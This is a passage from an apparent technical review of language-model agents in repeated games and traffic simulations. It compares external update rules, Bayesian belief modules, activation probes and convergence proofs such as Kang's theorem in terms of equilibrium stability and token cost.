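Separation did not always reduce the number of tokens used, the units of text by which model providers usually charge. The table gives the average number per simulated day in the main experiment.

| Network | One-reply agent | Two-reply agent | Separated, Rule 1 | Separated, Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nodes | 15,600 | 22,900 | 14,300 | 13,700 |
| Hearn | 96,400 | 110,800 | 57,600 | 66,100 |
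| Sioux Falls | 1.81 million | 2.57 million | 3.39 million | 3.12 million |

On Sioux Falls, the separated agents with Rule 1 used 87% more tokens than the one-reply agents and 32% more than the two-reply agents, which make twice as many calls. Longer replies may explain this, since the program resends them every day. The separated agents with Rule 1 finished the three-node simulation faster than the one-reply agents (9 minutes compared with 15) but took longer on Sioux Falls (82 minutes compared with 76).

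The larger saving in tokens comes from letting one agent represent a whole group. Xiao and colleagues' 11,793 individual travellers used about 57 million tokens per simulated day, roughly 17 times as many as the 528 separated agents with Rule 1. Their simulation used fewer tokens per agent, about 4,800 a day compared with 6,400. Unseparated agents can also represent groups, so this saving is not an argument for separation.

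### Two changes at once

The separated agent differs from the unseparated ones in two ways. A rule calculates its new probabilities, and its step size shrinks over time. Sun and Li compared agents that had both features with agents that had neither, so their experiment cannot show which feature produced the stability.

| | No shrinking limit on changes | Shrinking limit on changes |
|---|---|---|
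| The model writes the new probabilities | Oscillates, except for the two-reply agents on Sioux Falls | Not tested |
| A rule calculates the new probabilities | Not tested | Settles |

Sun and Li attribute the oscillation to the model not slowing its learning over time, although it could infer from the dialogue history how many days had passed. If they are right, the problem is the step size, and an agent that writes its own probabilities might also settle as long as something makes its changes shrink.

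Updates that shrink over time make behaviour settle, even when the signal driving them is worthless. This is easy to calculate in a small network from another study, *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025), in which 40 agents chose between two routes. Route 1 takes 20 minutes plus 3 for each traveller on it, and Route 2 takes 40 minutes plus 1 for each traveller on it. At equilibrium, 15 travellers take Route 1, 25 take Route 2, and everyone spends 65 minutes.

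Suppose one representative agent controls all 40 travellers and updates its strategy by Rule 1. The table shows what would happen around day 50 with different judgements and step sizes. In the first row, everyone moves to the previous day's faster route, as if the step size were 1.

| Route that the agent reinforces | Step size | Largest daily change in a route's share | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
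| The faster one | 1 | 100 points | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| The faster one | Constant, 0.3 | 22 points | Up to 0.20 |
| The faster one | Constant, 0.1 | 7 points | Up to 0.07 |
| The faster one | 1/(3 + *t*) | 1 point | About 0.01 |
| One chosen at random | 1/(3 + *t*) | 1 point | About 0.14 on an even split |

With shrinking steps, the agent that chooses at random is as stable as the one that always judges correctly. The two differ only in the gap between the routes' travel times. Random choices split the travellers evenly, with 20 on each route, and Route 1 then takes 80 minutes while Route 2 takes 60.

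Sun and Li's separated agents closed the gap, so their judgements must have contained useful information. It is still unknown whether those judgements would have been just as useful if the model had written the probabilities itself and a program had only limited how much they changed.

### Four missing controls

One control would keep the rule but hold the step size constant. A constant step still caps each day's change, so this control would show whether a fixed cap is enough or the cap has to shrink. The test needs several step sizes, since a large constant step causes oscillation by itself. For updates that use actual travel times, *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that equilibrium becomes unstable above a certain step size and play can then become chaotic. The largest safe step falls as the number of travellers grows, so a step size that works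 on a small network may fail on a busy one.

A program that always reinforces the fastest route, with the same constant step, would be a fair comparison. If the language-model agent stays as close to equilibrium as that program, the rule helps even without shrinking steps. If the agent swings as widely as the unseparated agents, the shrinking steps probably caused most of the stability.

Another control would let the model write a complete strategy and have a program move only part of the way towards it:

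*p*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *η*ₜ)*p*ₜ + *η*ₜ*q*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the current strategy, *q*ₜ the model's proposal and *η*ₜ the shrinking step. If 70% of travellers take a route and the model proposes 20%, a step of 0.1 gives a new share of 65%. The program has to record the 65% in the history, since the next day's travel times will depend on that share. It should also log the raw proposals, because the model may start proposing bigger changes if the history shows that its earlier ones were cut back.

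If these agents settle as well as the separated ones, the limit on the step would explain the stability, and asking for route names instead of probabilities adds nothing to it. If they settle further from equilibrium, or vary more between runs, the model's numbers are a weakness and it is better to ask only for names. This formula gives the same result as Rule 1 when the model proposes moving everyone to a single route, so large differences would have to come from more complicated proposals.

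A third test would replace the model's judgements with reinforced sets picked at random, matching how many routes the model usually names and how often it answers "None". This needs no language model, so it takes almost no compute. It should produce stable play with a lasting gap, as in the last row of the table above. If random sets bring the gap close to zero, the network is too easy to test reasoning. That would happen with two identical routes, where an even split is the equilibrium.

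Shuffling the model's real answers would not work as a substitute. Rule 1 with these steps weights all judgements equally, so if each answer names one route, the agent ends with the same strategy whatever order the answers come in.

The remaining control is an unseparated agent that is told to update more slowly. The instruction could be general, such as "make smaller changes as you gain experience," or it could give the exact limit for each day, which would let the researchers check how often the model exceeds it. If the agent follows the instruction and settles, a builder could get stability from a prompt, and the external rule would mainly guarantee it. If the agent exceeds the limit and oscillates, the external rule is useful because it enforces the limit.

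Liu and colleagues came closest to trying this. Their 40 agents wrote their own decisions, but the prompt gave them "behavioural inertia", a reluctance to change without good reason. On the first day, all 40 took Route 1, which is faster when empty, and spent 140 minutes on it. After six days, 15 were on Route 1 and 25 on Route 2, and they stayed at this equilibrium for the rest of the 20-day simulation.

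Liu and colleagues did not report the same experiment without the inertia instruction, so its contribution to that result is unknown. When they removed it in an experiment on departure times, the agents made large adjustments and converged more slowly or not at all. The prompts also told agents that other travellers were adjusting, and removing that statement led agents to leave earlier and earlier. Liu and colleagues say these ablations were not comprehensive. Even so, their route experiment shows that agents can reach equilibrium and stay there without the separation.

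All of these controls would take little compute on the three-node network. Three of them need a language model, and ten 50-day runs of each would use roughly 23 million tokens at the rates Sun and Li report. Their separated agents used more than that in seven simulated days on the Sioux Falls network.

### A checklist for claims about stability

Someone assessing a claim that separation stabilises play can check four things:

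1. The researchers ran every design several times, including the unseparated ones, and showed all the runs. Even if ten runs out of ten settle, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. A single run says almost nothing about how often a design fails.

2. They compared the agent with a simple program that uses the same step sizes and no language model. A program that picks the best response shows what good judgements can achieve, and one that picks at random shows how much calm the steps produce by themselves. The comparison should include distance from equilibrium as well as the size of the daily changes.

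3. They changed the game after play had settled. In the two-route example, suppose roadworks add 20 minutes to Route 1 on day 50, so that only 10 travellers should now use it. The relative gap jumps to about 0.10. Rule 1 with a constant step of 0.1 corrects this in 4 days, while with 1/(3 + *t*) it takes 26. During those 26 days, the strategy changes by less than a percentage point a day and looks perfectly stable. Xiao and colleagues recommend starting such comparisons from the same saved state, with and without the change. In their own simulation, a language model acting as traffic manager introduced road charges on day 50, but the runs with and without a manager already differed before then, so the effect of the charges is unclear.

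4. They tested a game without a potential function. Matching pennies, where Rule 2 keeps circling, is a simple choice. A harder test within traffic is the choice of departure time. *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* (2026) studies a general family of day-to-day adjustment processes for travellers who differ from one another. None of these processes can guarantee convergence, even from a starting point very close to equilibrium. If agents fail to settle in such a game, the cause may be the game itself, so the simple program should play it too.

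## Moving belief tracking and best response out of the model

Sun and Li's rules change only the strategy. That suits traffic, where no single driver matters much. An agent in a negotiation or a card game faces only a few opponents and gains most from working out how each of them plays, so a builder may prefer to move the belief update out of the model. The model interprets events, such as a threat or an unusual bid, or proposes hypotheses about the opponent, and a separate module revises the probabilities of the hypotheses after each round. Either code or the model chooses the action.

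### A Bayesian update by hand

The module usually follows Bayes' rule, which is simplest to state in terms of odds. To compare two hypotheses, it multiplies their current odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed action under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose an opponent is one of two types. In every round, the first type plays action A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, and each otherwise plays B. Seeing A doubles the odds that the opponent is the first type, because that type is twice as likely to play it. Seeing B divides those odds by three, because the first type plays B with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. If the odds start even and the opponent plays A, A and B, they end at 1 × 2 × 2 ÷ 3 = 4/3, so the probability of the first type is 4/7, or 0.571. If *b* is that probability,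 the chance that the next action is A is 0.8*b* + 0.4(1 − *b*), or 0.629.

An agent that under-reacts might change the log odds by only half the correct amount each time. This means multiplying the odds by the square root of each ratio, so the agent ends with odds of 1.155 and a probability of 0.536.

| Opponent's actions so far | Belief in first type, full update | Chance of A next | Belief in first type, half update | Chance of A next |
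|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| A | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.586 | 0.634 |
| A, A | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A, A, B | 0.571 | 0.629 | 0.536 | 0.614 |

Suppose that accepting a bet has a positive expected payoff only if the probability of A in the next round is above 0.62. Both agents decline before the first round and accept after the first A. After the B, the Bayesian agent still accepts, but the half-updating agent declines. The half-updating agent changes its action twice and the Bayesian agent only once, even though the half-updating agent's belief moves less. Smaller belief changes therefore do not guarantee steadier play.

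Half-updating is also slower. Against an opponent of the first type, the half-updating agent needs about 18 rounds on average to become 95% sure, while the Bayesian agent needs about 9.

### Correct updates can still produce oscillation

Suppose Ines's module has two hypotheses about Tom, that he drives north on 80% of mornings or on 20%. Tom's module has the same two about her. Both modules start with even odds on the two hypotheses and choose the north road when the roads are rated equally good.

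They meet on the north road on Monday. Each module raises the probability of the north-driving type to 0.8, which puts the chance of meeting on the north road again at 0.68, so both drive south on Tuesday. That evidence returns the probability to 0.5, and on Wednesday they meet on the north road. Their beliefs swing between 0.5 and 0.8 forever, although every update follows Bayes' rule exactly.

As in fictitious play, each driver treats the other's habits as fixed, so the two switch roads together. Adding hypotheses would not fix this, because two identical agents that see the same history and never randomise always choose the same road. The remedy is again to store a mixed strategy and use Rule 1 to move it towards each day's best response. An agent may need both a belief module and a limit on the strategy, because they solve different problems.

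### Early evidence that beliefs get lost on the way to actions

It was already clear in 2023 that a model could hold the right belief and act against it. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a game where the opponent had one action that was better whatever the model did. The model had to work out that the opponent would choose that action, then pick its own best response. The game had four versions with different payoffs, each played 20 times.

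| How the belief entered the dialogue | GPT-3.5 chose the best response | GPT-4 chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| The model was asked only for an action | 10–50% | 0–10% |
| The model first predicted the opponent's action | 25–65% | 60–75% |
| The prompt stated the opponent's action | 80–95% | 100% |

In the middle row, both models predicted the opponent correctly at least 95% of the time. GPT-3.5 then tended to overlook its prediction, while GPT-4 tended to revise its prediction. Fan and colleagues suggest presenting the model's belief to it as a given fact, as an external module does.

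They also found limits in the models' ability to form beliefs. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 took about three rounds to learn to beat an opponent who always played the same move. Against an opponent who chose one move 70% of the time, all three models did about as well as random guessing. With 2 points for a win and 1 for a tie, always playing the move that beats the opponent's most common one earns an average of 1.55 points per round, compared with 1 for random play. A program that counts moves would quickly find that reply.

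### Beliefs read from inside the model

Sobotka and colleagues took the chain apart in more detail, using three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games with two actions, the opponent followed a fixed strategy that the model could not see.
- In an extended form of Kuhn poker, three players each held one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
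- In The Chameleon, four players each gave a one-word clue to a secret word that one of them did not know.

Each game has hidden information that a good player would try to infer. The researchers trained linear probes on middle-layer activity from just before the model chose an action, and also asked the model directly what it believed. The probes predicted four of the five hidden quantities better than the model's stated beliefs did: the opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium, the opponent's card and the identity of the uninformed player. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout.

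The models' beliefs became less accurate when the inference took several steps. When the prompt described two possible opponents by their strategies, probes on the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. When each opponent had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. The models also represented the opponent's first and latest actions in a more accessible form than those in between, whereas a module that counts actions gives every round the same weight.

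Sobotka and colleagues tested the updates themselves on the problem worked above, with two known opponent types. They compared each change in the model's log odds with the change Bayes' rule requires, then calculated the correlation and fitted a line to the data from many games. An agent that always makes half of the correct change has a correlation of 1 and a slope of 0.5, so the two measures distinguish changes of the wrong size from changes unrelated to the evidence.

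For the decoded beliefs, the correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's slope started near 1 and dropped below it. Sobotka and colleagues interpret this drop as growing under-reaction to new evidence, but the slope would also fall if updates stayed large and became noisier, because it equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spreads. The difference matters for stability because small updates tend to leave an agent stuck, while noisy ones can keep it switching.

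These experiments do not measure whether play settles into a stable pattern. In the matrix-game tests of belief formation, both players' past actions came from fixed random strategies, so the model's own choices never affected the actions it was shown next.

### Letting code choose the best response

The models benefited only modestly from accurate beliefs. In the matrix games, Llama earned only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. A best response to its decoded belief would have gained 96.2% of what it missed. The other two models also missed much of the possible payoff, so there was room to earn more in about 95% of games.

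Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not reliably raise their payoffs. GPT-4 did score perfectly when told what its opponent would do, but that task only required comparing two payoffs. When a model is told that the opponent will play an action with probability 0.63, it has to weight four payoffs and compare the sums, which code does without error.

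Part of the failure came from Llama's bias toward the letter A, not from its beliefs. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. It still favoured A when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias, and using a program to select the action removes it.

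The case for outside code is weaker with newer models. In the appendix, Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that need no access to activations with GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last two, which reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every scenario, drifted away from Bayes' rule more slowly and mostly lacked the letter bias. GPT-5.4 mini, without a scratchpad, showed little remaining gap between belief and action in games with two actions, where a best response to its stated belief would have raised the expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%. Real negotiations offer far more options, so code may still help wherever it can list them and calculate their payoffs.

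### What a probe can and cannot tell a builder

A decoded belief is the most accurate estimate that a linear formula can extract from the model's activity, but the model doesn't necessarily use that estimate. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activity towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, the model's play moved towards the matching behaviour in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the rate for gpt-oss was about 50%.

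Llama's actions were also not always better when its beliefs about the opponent were more accurate. The opponent's type was hardest to decode in the version of the type problem where the prompt gave two possible payoff tables and no strategies, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have acted directly on the history and the payoffs, without working out the type.

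A control experiment tested whether the probes were doing the inference themselves. A linear formula given only the raw game information did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type, while the probes did much better. A more flexible probe showed the same drop in accuracy on multi-step problems, so the drop is not due only to the limits of a linear formula.

For the opponent's strategy, however, the formula that used only the raw history did nearly as well as the probe. Probes need access to the model's activations and thousands of practice games with known answers. In a simple repeated game, builders can get almost the same information without either by counting the opponent's actions.

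### Stated beliefs in poker and other small games

Stated beliefs, the only kind available from commercial models, can be poor. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (listed on the 2026 site of the machine-learning conference ICLR), Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They compared each one with two Bayesian answers, one based only on the cards and the other on both the cards and the opponent's actions.

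The model's stated beliefs were closer to the answer that ignored the opponent's actions, by 0.014 on a distance scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.017). That difference is small, but the model's other errors were large. It gave weak hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones.

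This can be consistent with the under-reaction that Sobotka and colleagues found in the same model, even though the two look like opposites. If the spread of the updates is four times too large and their correlation with the evidence is 0.06, the fitted slope is only 0.24. Someone who saw only the slope would conclude that the model was too cautious, when in fact its belief was changing a lot for little reason. A best response to such a belief could switch from round to round even against an opponent who never changed strategy.

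Two later studies found similar problems elsewhere. In small card, dice and board games, *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) measured how far agents' stated beliefs were from those that would be correct if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy. The total variation distance was 0.250 to 0.288, compared with 0.34 to 0.35 for an agent that considered every possibility equally likely. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) showed four versions of a Qwen model six histories of ten rounds each and asked for the probability of the opponent's next action. All four had larger errors than a constant guess, including two with extra training on this kind of question. Six histories is a small sample, but a constant guess should be easy to beat.

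### Four systems and what they hand over

The closest counterpart to Sun and Li's design is GRAIL, an agent that plays the card game Avalon. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) present it in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*. In their version of the game, four good players try to identify two evil ones. Players form parties to go on quests, and evil party members can secretly make a quest fail.

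GRAIL keeps its beliefs in a factor graph, a network that links each player's hidden role to the parties, votes and quest results. The graph also enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil. This matters because language models can miss simple consequences of such rules. Suppose two parties fail in a five-player game, one with Alice and Bob and the other with Carol and Dave. Each party must contain one evil player, so the fifth player, Eve, is good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to work this out.

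The language model reads the players' conversation and states whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. These answers set the starting probability that the player is evil to 0.5 + *β*, 0.5 − *β* or 0.5 respectively, where *β* is a preset number. If *β* is 0.2, for example, "higher" gives 0.7. The graph then combines this probability with the evidence from the quests, and a simple heuristic approves a party only if every member is more likely good than evil.

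As in Sun and Li's design, the model chooses a direction and the program sets the size of the change. But *β* grows during the game, while Sun and Li's steps shrink. *β* starts small because early conversation in Avalon contains little evidence. Sun and Li's traffic reports are equally informative every day, and their steps shrink because each new judgement is added to a strategy that already reflects the earlier ones. The right schedule depends on how informative each judgement is compared with everything before it.

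Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, leave more to the language model. Their agent, built mainly on GPT-4, writes hypotheses about another player in plain language, such as "this player always chooses rock". For each hypothesis, the model predicts the player's next move, and a program scores the prediction as +1 or −1. The program then updates the hypothesis's value *V*:

*V* ← *V* + 0.3(score − *V*)

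This has the same form as Rule 1 with a constant step of 0.3, but it applies to the credibility of a hypothesis instead of the probability of an action. The agent starts to rely on a hypothesis when its value reaches 0.7, which takes four correct predictions in a row from a starting value of zero. A single wrong prediction lowers the value from the maximum of 1 to 0.4, and it then takes two correct predictions to pass the threshold again.

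The threshold works well for predictable opponents but badly for mixed strategies. If an opponent plays rock 70% of the time, the hypothesis that predicts rock every time is right in 70% of rounds, and its value averages only 0.4. When no hypothesis passes the threshold, the agent defaults to the one it wrote most recently. Its plan can therefore change whenever the model generates a new hypothesis, so the model still causes some of the instability.

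*Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a workflow for negotiations in which neither side knows how much the other values each item. The workflow guides the language model through a Bayesian update of its beliefs about the other side's valuations as offers arrive, and adds a fairness test, which requires that neither side prefer the other's share to its own. The model still does the reasoning within this game-theoretic structure.

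The fourth system, ECON, also uses the terms "belief" and "equilibrium" but works differently from the first three. In *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), several language models answer the same mathematics or planning question, and a coordinating model combines their answers. A small neural network for each model produces a "belief state", which is a list of learned numbers, not a probability distribution over an opponent's strategy. It controls only two settings, the temperature and a penalty for repetition.

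ECON has a bound on how much the models lose while they learn, but the proof assumes that estimation errors and remaining losses shrink in proportion to 1/√*t*, so the bound depends on learning already going well. The models also share a goal and are rewarded partly for agreeing with the coordinator, so ECON is weak evidence about opponents with conflicting interests.

### What happens without the belief module

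Researchers tested three of these systems with part of the belief tracking removed. Hua and colleagues compared negotiations with and without the entire workflow.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Result | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahimirad and colleagues | The graph, leaving only the language model's judgements | Much lower win rates with smaller models | Winning |
| Rahimirad and colleagues | The language model's judgements, leaving only the graph | Still won 75% of games with the smallest model, but the full system did better overall | Winning |
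| Cross and colleagues | The scoring and refinement of hypotheses | Lower rewards in a game based on rock-paper-scissors | Reward |
| Xie and colleagues | The encoder that combines the agents' belief states | Accuracy 3.4 to 8.8 percentage points lower | Correct answers |
| Hua and colleagues | The whole workflow | Less efficient deals and more exploitation | Negotiation results |

The two GRAIL tests are the most informative because each removes one half of the separation. Most of GRAIL's strength came from the graph, and the language model's reading of the conversation added to it. With both halves, GRAIL's beliefs became accurate by about the third round instead of the fourth or fifth. GRAIL also won 10 of 15 games against human opponents, while an agent that reasoned with o4-mini won 4 of 15. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

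These results show that explicit beliefs can help an agent win, but not whether play settles. The closest evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Cross and colleagues paired agents with a partner that copied the agent's last move. Their agent cooperated more consistently, while the simpler language-model agents fell into cycles of alternating defection. Cross and colleagues did not count the cycles or report a switching rate, but researchers could calculate the rate from the actions recorded in the same experiments, with and without the belief module.

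An accurate belief should make play steadier against an opponent with a fixed strategy, because the belief eventually stops crossing the threshold between two actions. Ines and Tom's Bayesian modules show that an accurate belief doesn't necessarily make play steadier when both sides are learning.

### When the list of hypotheses is wrong

The main objection to an external Bayesian module is that someone has to supply the hypotheses and the probability of each action under them. The module can only redistribute probability among those hypotheses, whereas a language model can generate one that nobody wrote down.

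A wrong list of types can make the agent unstable, which is worse than a slightly inaccurate belief. Suppose the list contains the same two types, which play A with probability 0.8 or 0.4, but the real opponent plays A 60% of the time. If 66 of the first 100 actions are A, the module assigns more than 99.9% probability to the first type. If only 54 are A, it assigns more than 99.9% to the second. Both counts could easily occur by chance, so the module's predicted probability of A can move between about 0.8 and 0.4. If an action is worth taking only when that probability is above 0.7, the agent will adopt and abandon it even though the opponent's behavior has not changed.

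A hypothesis that allows no exceptions causes a different problem. If the module includes "Tom always drives north" and Tom takes the south road once because of roadworks, the probability of that hypothesis falls to zero and stays there. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, which keeps the updating inside the model, similarly requires that the agent not give zero probability to anything that can happen. So the problem applies to unseparated agents too, although their hypotheses are harder to inspect.

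The simplest fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis, for example that the opponent plays A with some fixed but unknown probability, with every value equally likely at first. After 60 A's in 100 rounds, the record is about 400 times as likely under this hypothesis as under the better of the two original types. If all three started with equal probability, the module would rely almost entirely on the catch-all and predict A with probability of about 0.6. After only ten rounds with six A's, the three hypotheses fit about equally well, so the module needs more rounds before it favours the catch-all. The catch-all also cannot capture patterns such as strict alternation.

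The language model can propose further hypotheses, as it does in *Hypothetical Minds*. This makes sense because it is hard to write a program that invents hypotheses but easy to write one that scores their predictions. In the ablation tests, GPT-4 sometimes found the right hypothesis by reasoning alone, but not consistently. Keeping several earlier hypotheses and scoring them against new moves helped most with difficult opponents. However, scoring cannot find the right hypothesis if the model never proposes it.

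The probabilities can come from data. Rahimirad and colleagues trained a small neural network on more than 100,000 recorded Avalon games to estimate how likely a player was to be evil, and found that 2,500 to 5,000 games were enough. A new negotiation or a private market will rarely have such a record, and the network's estimates will be wrong for players who behave differently from the recorded ones.

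Without records, a builder can sometimes query a model to see how it would act. To calculate the correct updates in poker, Sobotka and colleagues gave the opponent's model each possible card in turn and recorded the probability of the action it had taken. This works well if the opponent is that model and its probabilities are accessible. For any other opponent, the model's probabilities are only a guess about how that opponent plays.

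Even if the list of types is correct, the module's belief can become outdated when an opponent changes type. After 50 rounds against the first type, the module's log odds average about 16.7. If the opponent then switches to the second type's strategy, the module needs about 44 more rounds on average to return to even odds. A builder can allow for this by assuming a 5% chance before every round that the opponent has changed type. The belief before each new action then never exceeds 0.95, and it returns to even odds in about eight rounds or fewer. However, the belief also keeps moving when the opponent has not changed.

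An explicit module also makes it easier to detect a wrong list of hypotheses. Before each round, the program can record the probability it gives to each possible action, then check whether it predicts better than a simple count of past actions. If the count predicts better over a long stretch, the hypotheses are wrong or the opponent has changed. The program can then switch to the count and prompt the language model for new hypotheses.

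## Steadier play without an external update rule

An external rule needs a step size and a belief module needs a list of hypotheses, and a builder can get either wrong. Leaving the updating to the language model would be simpler, provided that play still settled. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that play eventually does settle under certain conditions. Other researchers have steadied agents that don't separate reasoning from updating using fewer resources, by changing the text the agents read or write before they move.

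### Why learning players can reach equilibrium

Kang builds on a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In it, players start with beliefs about each other's strategies, revise them by Bayes' rule and always play a best response. If no player's initial beliefs rule out anything that can happen, a condition known as a "grain of truth", the players come to predict each other accurately and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

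A player can predict an opponent who is also learning, because a strategy here means a complete plan for the repeated game, covering every possible history. "Take whichever road was faster last week" is one fixed plan, even though it leads to different choices as traffic changes. The players learn about each other's plans, whereas in fictitious play each player assumes that the opponent's actions all come from the same fixed probabilities.

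A short calculation shows why a grain of truth is enough. Suppose Tom's plan involves no randomness, and Ines initially gives it a probability of only 1%. Her beliefs then give the full sequence of Tom's choices a probability of at least 1%, however long it gets. Each time Tom does something she thought no more than 50% likely, the sequence's probability at least halves. Seven halvings would take it below 1%, so Tom can surprise her in this way at most six times.

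Language models do not reliably play a best response, partly because they draw their replies at random. Kang therefore weakens that part of the theorem and calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it meets two conditions:

- **Bayesian updating.** The agent has beliefs about the other players' plans and revises them by Bayes' rule.
- **Asymptotic best-response learning.** In the situations that actually arise, the agent's plan for the rest of the game eventually becomes almost as good, given its beliefs, as a best response.

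If every player meets both conditions and has a grain of truth, then with probability 1 play eventually gets close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game and stays close. This holds for any standard of closeness, though a stricter standard may take more rounds to reach.

Kang also describes a procedure that can satisfy the best-response condition. The agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays a best response to it. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most the probability that two such draws would differ. When Ines is 90% sure that Tom always drives north and otherwise thinks he always drives south, that probability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If she draws a new hypothesis every morning, 0.18 is also the chance that she changes roads from one day to the next. At 99% certainty it falls to about 0.02, so her play becomes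 steadier as she grows more certain, without anyone choosing a step size.

### Predicting one round or planning many

An agent can instead predict only the opponent's next move and respond to it. Akata and colleagues got GPT-4 to take turns by prompting it to do this. Kang proves a weaker result for such agents, that their play eventually reaches an equilibrium of the single-round game.

The difference is clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Kang's version, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player loses 5. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the partner does, so an agent that looks one round ahead always defects. If the partner punishes a defection by defecting for three rounds, an agent that plans ahead can compare four rounds of cooperation, which earn 12 points, with one defection and three rounds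 of punishment, which earn at most 5.

Kang tested this with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Battle of the Sexes, and three market-style games in which shops time their promotions, a helper's recipient may shirk, or a seller may deliver poor quality. Each game ran 20 times for at least 200 rounds. Kang compared three agent designs. The first chose its action directly, with reasoning switched off, the second predicted the opponent's move and then acted, and the third used the sampling procedure. The table gives the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which play matched an equilibrium, as a range across the five games.

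| What counted as a match | Acts directly | Predicts, then acts | Samples a hypothesis and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed equilibrium, payoffs known | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| A particular cooperative pattern, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any listed equilibrium, payoffs learned during play | 69–100% | 60–100% | 91–100% |
| A particular cooperative pattern, payoffs learned during play | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

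Matching any listed equilibrium is an easy test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count, so two players tossing coins would score 50%. The cooperative pattern is harder to match, but the prompt described it and told the agents to expect the opponent to follow it. The high scores therefore show that the planning agent could follow a pattern it had been given, but not that it would have found one on its own.

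The planning agent also partly separated reasoning from updating. The model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a fixed list. The agent then simulated several candidate strategies against that choice and used the one with the highest payoff. When the payoffs were unknown, a formula also updated the agent's beliefs about them. The experiment therefore supports doing without a step size, but gives weaker support for leaving all the updating to the model.

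Kang did not report switching rates. They would mean little in the promotion game, where the shops cooperate by taking turns.

### What the proof leaves open

Tom can surprise Ines only six times, but there is no limit on how late those surprises can come. If he plans to change roads on day 1,000, one of them may come then.

Closeness to equilibrium also has a limited meaning. Kang's measure gives most weight to the next few rounds, so differences that appear only after ten more rounds can add at most 0.001 to a distance that runs from 0 to 1. The equilibrium that play is close to may also change over time.

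The guarantee covers only the realised path, the history that the players actually produce. Two agents may settle into cooperation with quite wrong beliefs about how the other would react to a defection, since neither has seen one. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the agents to predict the effect of a new toll or a price cut.

Kang excludes from the theorem any game in which every player would do worse by openly committing to one action than by randomising. Examples are matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who knows your choice always wins. Ines and Tom's game is not excluded, because if Ines commits to the north road, Tom takes the south road and she arrives in 20 minutes, compared with an average of 25 if she tosses a coin.

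Even in that game, the grain of truth can fail. If Ines and Tom are identical and never randomise, they always choose the same road. If each correctly predicted the other's choice, each would take the opposite road, and both predictions would be wrong. They can therefore never learn to predict each other, however carefully they reason, and their beliefs must in effect have ruled out what happens. Random sampling can avoid this, because the two may draw different hypotheses one morning and take different roads.

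John Nachbar showed in 1997 that learning an opponent's strategy generally conflicts with best responding in every conceivable situation. Kang avoids this conflict by following Thomas Norman, who in 2022 required good predictions and responses only in situations that arise. For the sampling procedure, however, Kang assumes that each agent's list of hypotheses includes the opponent's actual strategy, and considers this easy to justify for the short lists in the experiments. But a list of simple plans such as "always defect" does not literally include "another agent that samples hypotheses and plans", so a builder should check the assumption before relying on it.

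It is also unclear whether language models keep updating like Bayesians over a long game. Kang cites research in which they approximately do so in stable, repeated settings. But Sobotka and colleagues found that the link between belief changes and evidence weakened by more than half within ten rounds, although newer reasoning models drifted more slowly.

There is better evidence that models can respond well to a belief once they have it. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) told eight models how many steps ahead their opponent would reason and checked whether they chose the best response. Reasoning models chose it much more reliably than the others, and many of the remaining errors in one game were arithmetic mistakes. The games were one-shot, so the models had no record of the opponent's play to learn from.

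### Changing what the history shows

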